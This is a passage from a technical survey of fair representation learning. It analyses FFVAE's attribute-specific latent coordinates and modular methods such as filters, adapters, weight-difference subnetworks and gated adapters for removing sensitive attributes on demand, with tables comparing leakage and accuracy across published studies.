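The hospital from the first section would delete the race coordinate and keep the age coordinate. To protect a subgroup such as Black women over 60, the owner deletes the race, sex and age coordinates together. One encoder with five reserved coordinates covers all 31 combinations of five attributes. Replacing coordinates with noise instead of deleting them keeps the vector the same length, so a vendor can use the same classifier design for every combination.

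The owner has to delete the relevant parts of b before release, because anyone who has b can infer the attributes from it. Releasing more than one version is also a problem, as with the encoders for different criteria in the previous section, because someone who has a version without race and a version without sex can combine them to get the full code.

Unlike VFAE, FFVAE doesn't need attribute labels for new people, only for training. Creager and colleagues consider this an advantage because practical and legal obstacles often prevent companies from collecting such information. Training labels may be scarce for the same reasons. *Semi-FairVAE* (2022) handles datasets that record the sensitive attribute for only some people, but it aims to remove that one attribute, not to let users choose among several.

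### When does deletion work?

Write R for everything that remains after the owner deletes b_i. Deletion removes the attribute a_i if R is independent of b_i and b_i predicts a_i almost perfectly. More precisely, if R is independent of b_i, then

I(a_i; R) ≤ H(a_i | b_i).

The right side is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the attribute still is to someone who knows b_i. It is zero if b_i determines the attribute. The proof takes two lines:

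I(a_i; R) ≤ I(a_i, b_i; R) = I(b_i; R) + I(a_i; R | b_i)

= 0 + I(a_i; R | b_i) ≤ H(a_i | b_i).

The first line holds because R carries at least as much information about a_i and b_i together as about a_i alone. In the second line, I(b_i; R) is zero because b_i and R are independent, and once b_i is known, R can't provide more information about a_i than the uncertainty that remains in a_i.

If R is only nearly independent of b_i, the term I(b_i; R) stays in the bound, so the leakage is at most I(b_i; R) + H(a_i | b_i). Raising γ lowers the first term, and raising α lowers the second. The same proof covers a subgroup if a_i and b_i stand for several attributes and their coordinates.

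Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people, and b_i, rounded to 0 or 1, gives the right group for 90% of the people. R is a single bit.

| Rounded b_i | R | People in group 0 | People in group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 500 |

R is 1 for half of the people at each value of b_i, so R and b_i are independent. But R is 1 for 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. A lender who approves people with R = 1 has a ΔDP of 0.20, even though the owner has deleted b_i and passed the independence test.

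No other R could produce a larger gap in this example. A decision that is independent of b_i can favor a group only through the people b_i puts in the wrong group. If the groups are the same size and have equally many errors, the gap is at most twice the error rate. The information bound applies more widely but is looser. The table shows it as a gap, converted using the formula by Gupta and colleagues from the previous section.

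| Accuracy of b_i | H(a_i given b_i) | Largest ΔDP by the information bound | Largest ΔDP in fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

Removing an attribute requires both conditions. A coordinate of pure noise is independent of everything, but deleting it removes no information about the attribute. Deleting a coordinate that copies the attribute exactly also fails if z contains a proxy for the attribute. When the sensitive attributes are correlated with each other, no code can meet both conditions exactly for all of them, so training has to compromise.

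### Shapes that correlate with position

Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE on one synthetic and two real datasets. On each, they trained the encoder on one part of the data, froze it, and removed the chosen coordinates. They then trained a small network on held-out data to predict an outcome that they had not used to train the encoder. They tried many settings for each method and plotted the Pareto front, the models for which no other was both more accurate and fairer.

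The synthetic dataset is a version of DSprites, a collection of about 700,000 images of white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background. The images differ in shape, size, rotation and position. Creager and colleagues turned each factor into a yes-or-no attribute and sampled the images so that shape correlated with horizontal position. They trained the encoder with labels for shape and size, and the later task was to predict whether the figure was on the left or the right.

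Creager and colleagues compared FFVAE with FactorVAE and β-VAE, which give extra weight to independence between coordinates but use no attribute labels. A fourth method, CVAE, was FFVAE with γ set to zero. Because FactorVAE and β-VAE reserve no coordinate for an attribute, they deleted whichever coordinate correlated most with it.

When the sensitive attribute was size, which has no relation to position, all methods were accurate and had a small ΔDP. When it was shape, FFVAE reduced ΔDP to almost zero with very little loss of accuracy, while none of the other methods lowered it by more than about 0.05. For combinations of shape and size, FFVAE matched or beat the others at almost every level of ΔDP.

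Under the sampling rule in the appendix, about 94% of the squares and 64% of the other shapes are on the right, so a perfect classifier would have a ΔDP of about 0.30. Because squares make up only about 14% of the images, a classifier could reach parity by changing its predictions for 30% of the squares, or about 4% of all the images. FFVAE's small loss of accuracy is partly due to this imbalance, and parity would have required a larger loss if the groups had been equal in size.

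Creager and colleagues also trained probes to predict shape from the shape coordinate alone and from the rest of the code. As α rose, shape became easier to predict from its own coordinate and harder to predict from the rest. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict shape from the true values of the five other factors, including position, without the image. With α at zero, shape was slightly harder to predict from the rest of the code than from these factors, and raising α made it harder still. The rest of the code must therefore have lost some information about position too, since the true position alone gives some information about shape.

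The two weights, α and γ, are hard to set. Creager and colleagues scored the codes by the mutual information gap, which is high when one coordinate holds much more information about a factor than any other coordinate. Raising α improved the score, but raising γ improved it only when α was at least 300. At low values of α, raising γ lowered the score, probably because training became unstable.

### Neighborhoods and crime

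Communities and Crime is a dataset of 1,994 neighborhoods, with about 120 statistics on each. The three sensitive attributes were the share of Black residents, the average income of Black residents, and the share of residents who don't speak English well. The outcome was the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attributes were somewhat correlated with one another, and Creager and colleagues say research on disentanglement offers little guidance for that case.

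FFVAE was generally more accurate than the other methods, though not for every combination of attributes. FactorVAE tended to be the best of the others. Creager and colleagues think FFVAE's lead comes from the attribute labels, which the other methods did not use. Some of the differences between the curves may be due to chance, because the dataset has fewer than 2,000 rows to divide among training the encoder, training the classifier and testing.

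### Celebrity faces

The hardest test used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The sensitive attributes were "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male", and the outcome was heavy makeup. Creager and colleagues chose these three attributes because they correlate only weakly with each other but strongly with other labels. They tested each attribute alone and the 12 subgroups formed by combining the values of two attributes, four for each pair.

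Training against a discriminator no longer worked well on these larger images, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a formula that gives a somewhat biased estimate of the total correlation directly from each batch. They compared FFVAE only with β-VAE.

Neither method was better overall. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every level of ΔDP. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, it found no solution with a low ΔDP. Creager and colleagues say that no model performed robustly on all subgroups in the real data.

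The result for the second subgroup matters most to an owner who wants to choose attributes later. The owner can delete any set of coordinates, but the resulting gap may be small for one set and large for another. The owner can't tell from the training objective which sets will leave a large gap, and so has to test each combination before releasing it.

### Means, samples and repeated draws

When Creager and colleagues trained the CelebA classifiers on the encoder's means instead of random samples of z, accuracy rose but ΔDP became much worse. Louizos and colleagues had seen the same effect in VFAE. The disentanglement term applies to the distribution of the samples, so it does not limit what the means reveal.

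An owner therefore has to release samples, but it is hard to choose how many. The classifiers overfitted with a single sample per image, so Creager and colleagues drew a new one for every batch. But a vendor who receives many samples for the same person can average them to get close to the mean. An adversarial vendor has reason to do this, though an indifferent one does not. In the earlier VFAE example, a vendor could identify the group 54% of the time from a single sample and 84% of the time from the average of 100.

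### What later methods changed

The discriminator was one of the first parts of FFVAE that other researchers tried to replace. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) describes adversarial training as prone to unstable convergence. It instead uses contrastive learning, which compares examples with one another, to separate the sensitive part of the code from the rest.

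*Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues, 2021) reduced the labeling that training requires. Its method, GroupVAE, trains on pairs of images that share either the sensitive or the non-sensitive attributes, and pulls together the two images' codes for the attributes they share. Training requires knowing which attributes match, but not their values. Downstream classifiers then use only the part of the code for the non-sensitive attributes.

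Other successors give up some flexibility to handle information that the outcome and the sensitive attribute share. In CelebA, for example, a mustache is related to both gender and the label "attractive". *README* (2020) adds a code for this shared information alongside the codes for the outcome and the protected attribute. Jang and Wang argued in *FADES* (2024) that FFVAE and similar methods have conflicting goals when the outcome and the attribute are correlated.

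FADES uses four codes, one each for the outcome, the attribute, the information they share and everything else. Training reduces how much the outcome and the attribute reveal about each other once the shared code is known. The shared code could achieve this by holding all the information about both, so another term rewards uncertainty in predictions made from the shared code alone. Like FFVAE, FADES uses shuffled batches to make the codes independent.

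*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four codes and adds two classifiers. One is trained to predict the outcome from the attribute's code, and the other to predict the attribute from the outcome's code. The encoder is trained to make both classifiers as uncertain as possible.

Unlike FFVAE, FADES and CAD-VAE need the outcome label to train the encoder, so an owner who doesn't know the vendor's task can't use them as designed. In their experiments, they also handle one sensitive attribute at a time, so the owner has no subset to choose.

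*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer et al., 2026) likewise fixes the task and the attribute in training, but the number of coordinates kept is determined during training. The method compares each coordinate's variance among people with the same outcome, V_y, with its variance among people in the same sensitive group, V_s, and keeps the coordinate if V_s/(V_y + V_s) is above one half. For example, a coordinate with V_y = 1 and V_s = 3 has a ratio of 0.75, so it is kept. A small variance within groups suggests that the coordinate mostly records the group, so the classifier doesn't receive it.

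FairSplit uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel statistic similar in spirit to VFAE's MMD penalty, instead of an adversary. Training lowers the dependence between the kept coordinates and the attribute, and raises it for the dropped ones. As in FFVAE, the dropped coordinates can hold the sensitive information. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the groups' average scores, but only for a linear classifier. Like LFR's proof, this doesn't protect against a vendor who trains a more complex classifier, and a nonlinear probe could still recover the attribute from the kept coordinates.

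### FFVAE as a baseline

Newer methods usually beat FFVAE in their own papers, but few of these papers test what FFVAE was designed to do. *README* reports gaps between groups that are smaller than FFVAE's by 3.1 to 16.4 points for equal opportunity and by 6.3 to 12.6 points for equalized odds, at similar accuracy. However, FFVAE is trained for demographic parity, not for either of these criteria.

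The comparison by Tran and colleagues has other problems. Like Creager and colleagues, they predicted position on the correlated DSprites images, and GroupVAE had parity gaps of 0.002 compared with 0.004 for FFVAE. But an ordinary network with no fairness method reached 99% accuracy with a gap of only 0.007 for shape. A classifier that accurate has nearly the same gap as the data, so shape and position can't have been correlated much in the test images.

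For an ordinary network that predicts baldness in CelebA with 98% accuracy, Tran and colleagues report a demographic parity value of 0.99 for gender. If this were a difference in positive rates, the network would call almost everyone of one sex bald, which is impossible at that accuracy. The value must measure something else, perhaps a ratio. Their results for predicting "attractive" are also hard to believe, because they report 97.8% accuracy for FFVAE and only 79.9% for a network trained directly on the photographs.

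Ma, Xiao and colleagues compared CAD-VAE with FFVAE and five other methods on four image datasets. The table gives the results for CAD-VAE and FFVAE.

| Outcome and sensitive attribute | FFVAE accuracy | FFVAE ΔDP | CAD-VAE accuracy | CAD-VAE ΔDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA: smiling, gender | 89.2% | 0.072 | 93.9% | 0.065 |
| UTKFace photographs: over 35, gender | 76.6% | 0.201 | 82.8% | 0.137 |
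| Cats and dogs: species, fur color | 72.9% | 0.110 | 78.1% | 0.069 |
| Colored digits: digit, color | 95.2% | 0.092 | 98.4% | 0.108 |

CAD-VAE is more accurate on all four, as expected, since its encoder is trained on the outcome. FFVAE has the smallest gap of all seven methods on the colored digits. It does worst on UTKFace, where its equalized odds gap of 0.269 was the largest of the seven, compared with 0.045 for CAD-VAE.

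*CAD-VAE*'s lead on CelebA depends on the version of the paper. In the preprint (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the method had an accuracy of 92.3% and a ΔDP of 0.112, a larger gap than FFVAE's. The figures for all six competing methods are the same in both versions. Ma, Zhao and colleagues seem to have improved their own method between versions without retuning the others, so part of its lead may come from extra tuning.

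Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, split the code into a part for the outcome and a part for private information, and discard the private part after training. In their comparison, FFVAE tends to be fairer but less accurate. On the Adult income data, FFVAE has the smallest gap in positive rates of seven methods, 0.09, with 80% accuracy, while Klein and Nabi's method has a gap of 0.13 and 85% accuracy. On CelebA, FFVAE has a gap of 0.07 and 89% accuracy, while their method has a gap of 0.14 and 98% accuracy.

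Klein and Nabi copied their FFVAE figures from the FADES paper instead of running FFVAE themselves, and the figures in *CAD-VAE* are almost the same for the datasets that both cover. The recent evidence on FFVAE may therefore come largely from one set of runs. Each test by Klein and Nabi and by Ma and colleagues uses one outcome and one sensitive attribute. These tests measure how much worse FFVAE does than encoders built for a single known task. None of them deletes different combinations of coordinates from one trained encoder, which Creager and colleagues did in 2019.

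## Can separate modules remove attributes on demand?

FFVAE users have to list every sensitive attribute before training, because the encoder reserves a coordinate for each. Another approach keeps one main model and trains a small module for each attribute. Users add the modules for the attributes they want to remove and leave out the rest. With some of these methods, they can train a module for a new attribute after finishing the main model.

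### One filter for each attribute

In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) imagine a button that reads "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They assume that someone who presses it expects recommendations that don't depend on gender in any way. Another user might want the system to ignore both gender and age.

Their data are graphs, which are networks of nodes such as users and movies, joined by links such as ratings. An encoder gives each node a vector, and the vectors of two nodes predict the link between them. For each sensitive attribute k, Bose and Hamilton add a filter f_k, a small network that turns a user's vector z into another vector of the same length. If a user wants to remove a set S of attributes, the system averages the outputs of the filters for those attributes:

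z_S = (1/|S|) · Σ f_k(z), summed over the attributes k in S.

Each training step draws a random set S of attributes, including each one with probability one half. For each attribute in S, an adversary is trained to predict it from the average, while the encoder and filters are trained to prevent this and still predict the links.

The filters have to train together, because averaging their outputs can undo what each achieves alone. Suppose one coordinate of z records only gender and another records only age. A gender filter that sets the first to zero works perfectly by itself, as does an age filter that sets the second to zero. For a user with z = (1, 1), the filters output (0, 1) and (1, 0), which average to (0.5, 0.5). Both attributes remain at half strength, and a probe can recover them as easily as before.

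Training on random sets can prevent this, but it can also make a filter discard information about other attributes. The age filter's output must have the same average for every age group, since some users remove only age. The average of the age and gender filters' outputs must also meet this condition, since other users remove both. The gender filter's output must therefore meet it too, so the filter has to discard much of the information about age, even for users who want to keep it. Trained filters meet these conditions only approximately, so the loss in practice may be smaller. Bose and Hamilton's three research questions do not cover whether the attributes a user keeps remain useful.

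### Combinations that training never included

On MovieLens, a set of a million movie ratings, the sensitive attributes were gender, age and occupation. Bose and Hamilton compared the filters with separate encoders, each trained to remove one attribute. The table gives the probe's AUC for gender and its accuracy for age and occupation.

| | No removal | Separate encoder for this attribute | Filters | Guessing the largest group |
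| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

The filters removed slightly more information about the three sensitive attributes than the separate encoders did, which Bose and Hamilton attribute to correlations between the attributes. The typical error in predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01, an increase of 17%, although they describe it as roughly 10%.

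Bose and Hamilton tested unseen combinations of attributes on Reddit, a website divided into topical communities. Reddit users are pseudonymous, so the sensitive attributes were whether a user had commented in each of ten randomly chosen popular communities. The probe's AUC was only 0.025 worse on the 10% of combinations withheld from training. On this dataset, the filters removed less sensitive information than separate encoders did, whereas on MovieLens they removed more.

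They also tried longer lists of attributes. Fifty attributes have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so the filters were trained on almost none of the sets a user could pick. The average AUC on held-out data was 0.569 with 20 attributes and 0.519 with 50. This fits the argument about averages, since each filter must discard more as the list grows.

Removal failed on Freebase, a database of facts, where the "sensitive" attributes were common type labels such as being an award nominee. A probe still predicted them with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81, and the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. Predicting the facts probably requires such labels.

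Each adversary tests one attribute at a time, so the filters don't guarantee fairness to subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. Bose and Hamilton also worry that offering fairness on request could create new inequalities if, for example, women ask for it more often than men.

Later recommender systems reused the filters. Li and colleagues propose using one filter per attribute and combining the outputs, as an alternative to a filter for every combination of attributes. *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation* (2023) applies the same filters to users and items, with an extra vector that indicates whether the input is a user or an item.

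### Why switch removal off?

The next methods work on language models. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, use two search queries to argue for removing attributes on demand. A search engine should probably ignore gender when somebody asks how to become a CEO, but it may need gender to answer a question about early symptoms of pregnancy. Ordinary adversarial training permanently changes the model's weights, so an operator who wants both behaviors has to run two models.

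Their method, DAM, builds on BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector through a stack of layers. The larger version, BERT-Base, has about 110 million weights, and BERT-Mini has about 11 million. DAM adds adapters, which are small networks inserted into BERT's layers. Training has three stages:

1. Train one adapter on the task, with BERT's own weights frozen.
2. Train one adapter for each sensitive attribute against an adversary, using a gradient reversal layer and no task loss.
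3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer on the task and the adversaries together.

The fusion layer outputs a weighted average of the adapters' vectors, and the weights depend on the text. An operator who wants the original behavior uses the task adapter alone.

DAM is only partly modular, because its adapters can be reused but its fusion layer has to learn how to mix a particular set of them. Kumar and colleagues trained separate versions for gender, for age and for both. Five attributes could need up to 31 fusion layers, one for each combination of attributes. For a single attribute, DAM has 24.8 million trainable weights on BERT-Base, nearly a quarter as many as BERT-Base itself.

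### Storing a removal as changes to a few weights

*Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, by Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, introduces ModDiffy, which needs no fusion layer. It stores each removal as a list of changes to the main model's weights. If θ stands for the main model's weights and δ_i for the changes that remove attribute i, the operator runs the model with weights θ + δ_i. To remove several attributes, the operator adds all their changes:

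θ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k.

Most entries of δ_i are zero. Each is the product of a mask, which decides whether the weight changes at all, and a value, which sets the size of the change. Training adjusts both to minimize the sum of three losses:

- The task loss is the ordinary prediction error of the model with weights θ + δ_i.
- The removal loss comes either from an adversary with gradient reversal or from the MMD penalty that VFAE also uses.
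- The sparsity loss estimates how many masks are open. A plain count has no useful gradient, so training uses the estimated probability that each mask is open.

ModDiffy then keeps only the largest changes, up to 1% of the weights for BERT-Base and 5% for BERT-Mini, and trains these a little further. All the modules use the same final classifier, which keeps their output vectors in a common format. This is meant to make adding modules possible.

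Hauzenberger and colleagues trained the modules in two ways. In parallel training, each batch updates the main model on the task and then updates each module. In post-hoc training, they trained and froze the main model and its classifier before training any module. Only post-hoc training lets an owner add a module for another attribute to a model already in use. Unlike FFVAE, both methods need outcome labels, so they suit an owner who knows the task.

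Removing an attribute sometimes requires changing very few weights. In parallel training on BERT-Base, the module for the gender of people who wrote a set of tweets changed 0.01% of the weights, or about 11,000. The module for their age changed the full 1% allowed. When Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the modules for the same attribute mostly changed different weights, so the location of those weights is weak evidence of where the model stores the attribute.

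### A dial instead of a switch

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replace the switch with a dial. Their module, ConGater, follows each of the model's layers and multiplies every coordinate of the layer's output by a gate value between 0 and 1. A small network computes a number x for each coordinate from the output itself, and the gate value is

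g = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eˣ).

The operator sets ω anywhere from 0 to 1.

| | x = −4 | x = 0 | x = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ω = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ω = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| ω = 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

At ω = 0, every gate is fully open and the model behaves as if the module were absent. At ω = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary sigmoid function, and the gates shrink coordinates with a very negative x almost to zero. The effect of ω isn't quite linear, since each gate closes 58% as far at ω = 0.5 as it does at ω = 1.

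Training first sets ω to 0 and trains the main model on the task, then sets ω to 1 and trains the module on the task and the adversary together. It never uses the values in between, so it wasn't obvious that they would work. Shrinking a coordinate by the same factor for everybody removes no information, because a probe can scale it up again. Masoudian and colleagues therefore retrained the probes at each setting of ω, and found that leakage fell steadily as ω rose while task accuracy stayed about the same.

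In one example, the model read a female physician's biography with the gender dial at 0 and classified her as a nurse. Turning up the dial changed the predicted probabilities, so a user can see how much the decision depended on gender.

The dial also worked in a search engine, where the aim was to make the ten best results for each of 215 test queries neutral with respect to gender. Search quality was measured as the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, and the neutrality score has a maximum of 1.

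| | Search quality | Neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Whole model retrained with the strongest penalty | 0.079 | 0.972 |

One trained ConGater can remove an attribute at any strength, while the usual method needs a new model for each strength. At the strongest setting, ConGater also kept about twice the search quality of the usual method.

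An operator who can turn the dial down to 0 can also use the original, biased model. Masoudian and colleagues warn about this and say they don't intend the method for misuse in areas such as job recommendation. Modules therefore suit an operator whom the owner trusts. An adversarial vendor would leave them out, so an owner who doesn't trust the vendor should release only the filtered vectors.

### How much do the modules remove?

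Rekabsaz and colleagues in Linz worked on all three language-model methods and tested them on the same three datasets. The first has about 430,000 short biographies, without names or pronouns. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The second has about 62,000 tweets to classify as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The sensitive attribute is whether the tweet is in African American or White American dialect, as estimated by another model. The third, PAN16, has about 200,000 tweets, and the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. It has two sensitive attributes, the author's gender and age group, with five age groups.

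The table shows results for the first two datasets on BERT-Base, before and after adversarial training to remove the sensitive attributes. The probe's score is its average accuracy across the groups, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Occupation accuracy | Gender probe | Hate speech accuracy | Dialect probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 84.8 → 84.9 | 67.8 → 58.9 | 82.3 → 84.8 | 95.9 → 73.5 |
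| ModDiffy, post-hoc | 84.1 → 84.5 | 67.2 → 61.6 | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.0 → 66.0 |
| ModDiffy, parallel | 84.1 → 84.2 | 67.2 → 53.7 | 82.0 → 81.2 | 93.0 → 75.4 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 84.6 → 85.0 | 67.3 → 58.7 | 81.0 → 81.0 | 92.9 → 67.5 |

Removal barely reduced accuracy on either task, but it was far from complete, especially for dialect. With the MMD penalty instead of an adversary, ModDiffy's dialect probe stayed at 85.5% or higher.

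The order of the methods in the table means little because the results come from different papers. Adversarial training of all of BERT-Base left the dialect probe at 73.0% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and at 84.5% in Hauzenberger and colleagues', although the two papers share authors. Differences of that size between methods from different papers therefore can't be trusted. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable, and in those the modules usually removed about as much attribute information as retraining the whole model, or more.

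A lower probe score doesn't always mean fairer decisions. Masoudian and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates between groups as they increased the strength of attribute removal. The gap shrank slightly for biographies and hate speech, but they conclude that removing an attribute doesn't reliably reduce it. This is expected, since hiding an attribute is meant to achieve demographic parity, while the gap they measured relates to equalized odds.

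### When do modules interfere?

ModDiffy trains each module separately, so two modules added together may not do what either was trained to do. Suppose a weight of 1 carries a signal that is a proxy for both gender and age. The gender and age modules each learn to change this weight by −1, which removes the signal. With both modules added, the weight is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the signal returns with the opposite sign and a probe can detect it as easily as before.

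Two modules are most likely to interfere with each other when their attributes share proxies, because both modules then correct the same signal. They can also interfere when they change different weights, because a change in one layer alters the input to the other module's layers.

The table gives probe scores for gender and age on PAN16, with ModDiffy and adversarial training. Guessing would score 50% for gender and 20% for age.

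| Model and training | Attribute | No removal | Its own module | Both modules added | One module trained on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base, post-hoc | Gender | 70.4 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 52.6 |
| | Age | 53.6 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BERT-Base, parallel | Gender | 70.4 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 52.3 |
| | Age | 53.6 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 28.3 |
| BERT-Mini, post-hoc | Gender | 64.8 | 55.7 | 59.3 | 56.7 |
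| | Age | 46.8 | 34.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| BERT-Mini, parallel | Gender | 64.8 | 55.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| | Age | 46.8 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 33.7 |

On BERT-Base, adding both modules worked nearly as well as using each alone, although task accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.3% with post-hoc modules. Hauzenberger and colleagues conclude that an operator can merge modules effectively. The BERT-Mini results, in an appendix, are worse. With parallel training, the gender module alone lowered the gender probe's score by 8.9 points, but the gender and age modules together lowered it by only 4.1 points. The difference is several times the variation between runs.

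One module trained on both attributes avoids the problem, and it was the best or nearly the best choice in every row. But this again requires a separate module for each combination of attributes.

ConGater combines two attributes by multiplying their gate values. Since these lie between 0 and 1, multiplying them can't flip a signal's sign, but a coordinate that both gates halve is reduced to a quarter of its value. Masoudian and colleagues found that each dial also affected the probe for the other attribute, so an operator has to test pairs of settings. For example, leakage of both attributes was lowest with the age dial at 1 and the gender dial at only 0.1.

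DAM's fusion layer removed the two attributes best, because it trains on them together. On BERT-Base with both adapters, the gender probe scored 51.6% and the age probe 22.0%, both close to guessing, while task accuracy stayed at about 92.4%. When the whole model was retrained on both attributes instead, the age probe scored 27.4%.

### Removing one attribute and keeping the other

Modules should also leave the unselected attributes alone, as for the hospital in the first section that needed to drop race and keep age. On PAN16, removing gender also removed much of the age information. With DAM on BERT-Base, removing only gender lowered the age probe's score from 42.9% to 28.1%. ModDiffy's parallel gender module lowered it from 53.6% to 32.2%. Both drops eliminated about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing.

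Some of this loss is unavoidable if the attributes share proxies, and Hauzenberger and colleagues take it as a sign that gender and age are correlated in the data. But part of it depends on how the module is trained. The post-hoc gender module left the age probe at 45.4%, so an operator who wants to keep age information may prefer it, though it also removed less gender information than the parallel module.

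Hauzenberger et al. and Masoudian et al. both warn against generalizing from PAN16, the only suitable dataset they had with more than one attribute. None of the language-model experiments combines three or more modules.

### Recommenders that let users choose

Recommender systems are the most plausible place for individual users to choose which attributes are removed. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective Fairness in Recommendation via Prompts* that age helps a system suggest songs popular with a listener's peers, but the same listener may sometimes want to hear something else. They propose letting users turn the use of each attribute on or off at any time.

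PFRec freezes a model that predicts which product a user will click on next from their past clicks. It then trains small adapters and a prompt, which is a short series of vectors placed before the click history. An adversary tries to predict the sensitive attributes from the resulting user vector. On a shopping dataset, the score of a probe predicting gender fell from 0.900 to 0.784, and the share of tests in which the right product appeared in the top ten fell from 71% to 63%. Filters in the style of Li and colleagues lowered the probe's score to 0.798 and the share to 58%.

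However, PFRec trains a prompt and adapters for every combination of attributes, so it makes each version smaller without reducing the number of versions. The prompt also includes the user's own attributes, so someone who wants the system to ignore their gender must still disclose it.

Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *UP5*, criticize PFRec for this growth in versions. Their method trains one prompt per attribute for a recommender built on a language model, and another module combines the prompts for the attributes the user chooses. The recommender's own weights stay fixed.

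Before removing any attributes, Hua and colleagues tested in three ways whether they could be predicted from the model. Asking the model in words for a user's gender gave an AUC of about 0.50, the same as guessing. Trained prompts reached 0.71 on MovieLens, and a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors reached 0.75. On a set of insurance purchases, the classifier predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.76. Questions in words may have failed because the model had learned from numbered users and movies. A recommender may still use an attribute even if it can't answer a question about it.

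### Projections and learned gates

*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) uses Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. For each attribute, the method computes a projection, a fixed matrix that removes the directions a probe uses to predict the attribute. For several attributes, it adds two sets of gates. One sets the strength of each projection, and the other controls small adapters that restore information useful for recommendations.

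The user's history determines both sets of gates, so users can't choose which attributes to remove. Cui and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens by having the model pick the next film from a list of 100. Leakage is how far a probe's AUC is from 0.5, in percentage points, averaged over an attribute's groups.

| Attribute removed | Right film ranked first | Leakage before | Leakage after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
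| None | 58.0% | – | – |
| Gender | 39.7% | 21.9 | 0.9 |
| Age | 38.2% | 19.1 | 0.6 |
| Occupation | 38.6% | 12.4 | 1.7 |
| All three | 56.1% | 17.8 on average | 0.17 |

Removing one attribute lowered accuracy by about 19 points, but removing all three lowered it by only 2. Cui and colleagues credit the smaller drop to the adapters, which they designed to handle several attributes. The low leakage is harder to explain. The weights on the projections must add up to 1, so the gates can't apply all three at full strength. If each weight is one third, a direction that records only gender keeps two thirds of its size, and a probe can still detect gender from it. The gates act in every layer, which could shrink the signal further, but the design doesn't guarantee that it disappears. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

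The comparison with UP5 is also uneven, because UP5 uses its original configuration, with a different main model. On the insurance data, UP5 ranked the right product first in 81% to 83% of tests, compared with 54% to 57% for the new method. The paper's text mentions this lead only for marital status, but its table shows it in all four settings. Most of the gap probably comes from the main model, since Llama reached only 57.7% with no attributes removed.

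Users of a chatbot can also ask it to ignore an attribute. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tests this for recommendations such as jobs, where only pronouns or social roles indicate the user's gender. It argues for prompting because other methods need access to the model's weights and are beyond most users. Instructions to avoid bias improved fairness by up to 74%, but in some cases the model overcorrected. The instruction changes what the model recommends but does not remove the attribute from its internal vectors.

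According to the survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), one common test of these systems changes the gender or age stated in the prompt and measures how much the recommendations change. This can detect whether a system uses a stated attribute, but a probe is still needed to find an attribute that the model has inferred from the user's history.

### From BERT to larger models

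The language-model evidence comes mostly from small models. DAM and ModDiffy were tested on BERT-Mini and BERT-Base. Masoudian and colleagues also found that a module can lower leakage with little loss of task accuracy on RoBERTa-Base, which is about the same size as BERT-Base. The dialect probe's score fell from 93.2% to 73.9%, and task accuracy rose slightly.

Cui and colleagues use a Llama model that is roughly ten times larger, but they test a different method, so their work doesn't replicate any of these results. It supports the general idea that small added parts can reduce leakage in a frozen model, but it doesn't show that an operator can train modules separately on such a model and add any subset of them.

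ModDiffy's modules interfered seriously with each other in a model with 11 million weights, but hardly at all in one with 110 million. Larger models may have more room to keep attributes apart, which would favor modules. But the modules were also limited to 5% of the weights in the smaller model and 1% in the larger, and two models tested on one dataset are too few to establish a trend.

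## Can an attribute be removed that the encoder was not trained to remove?

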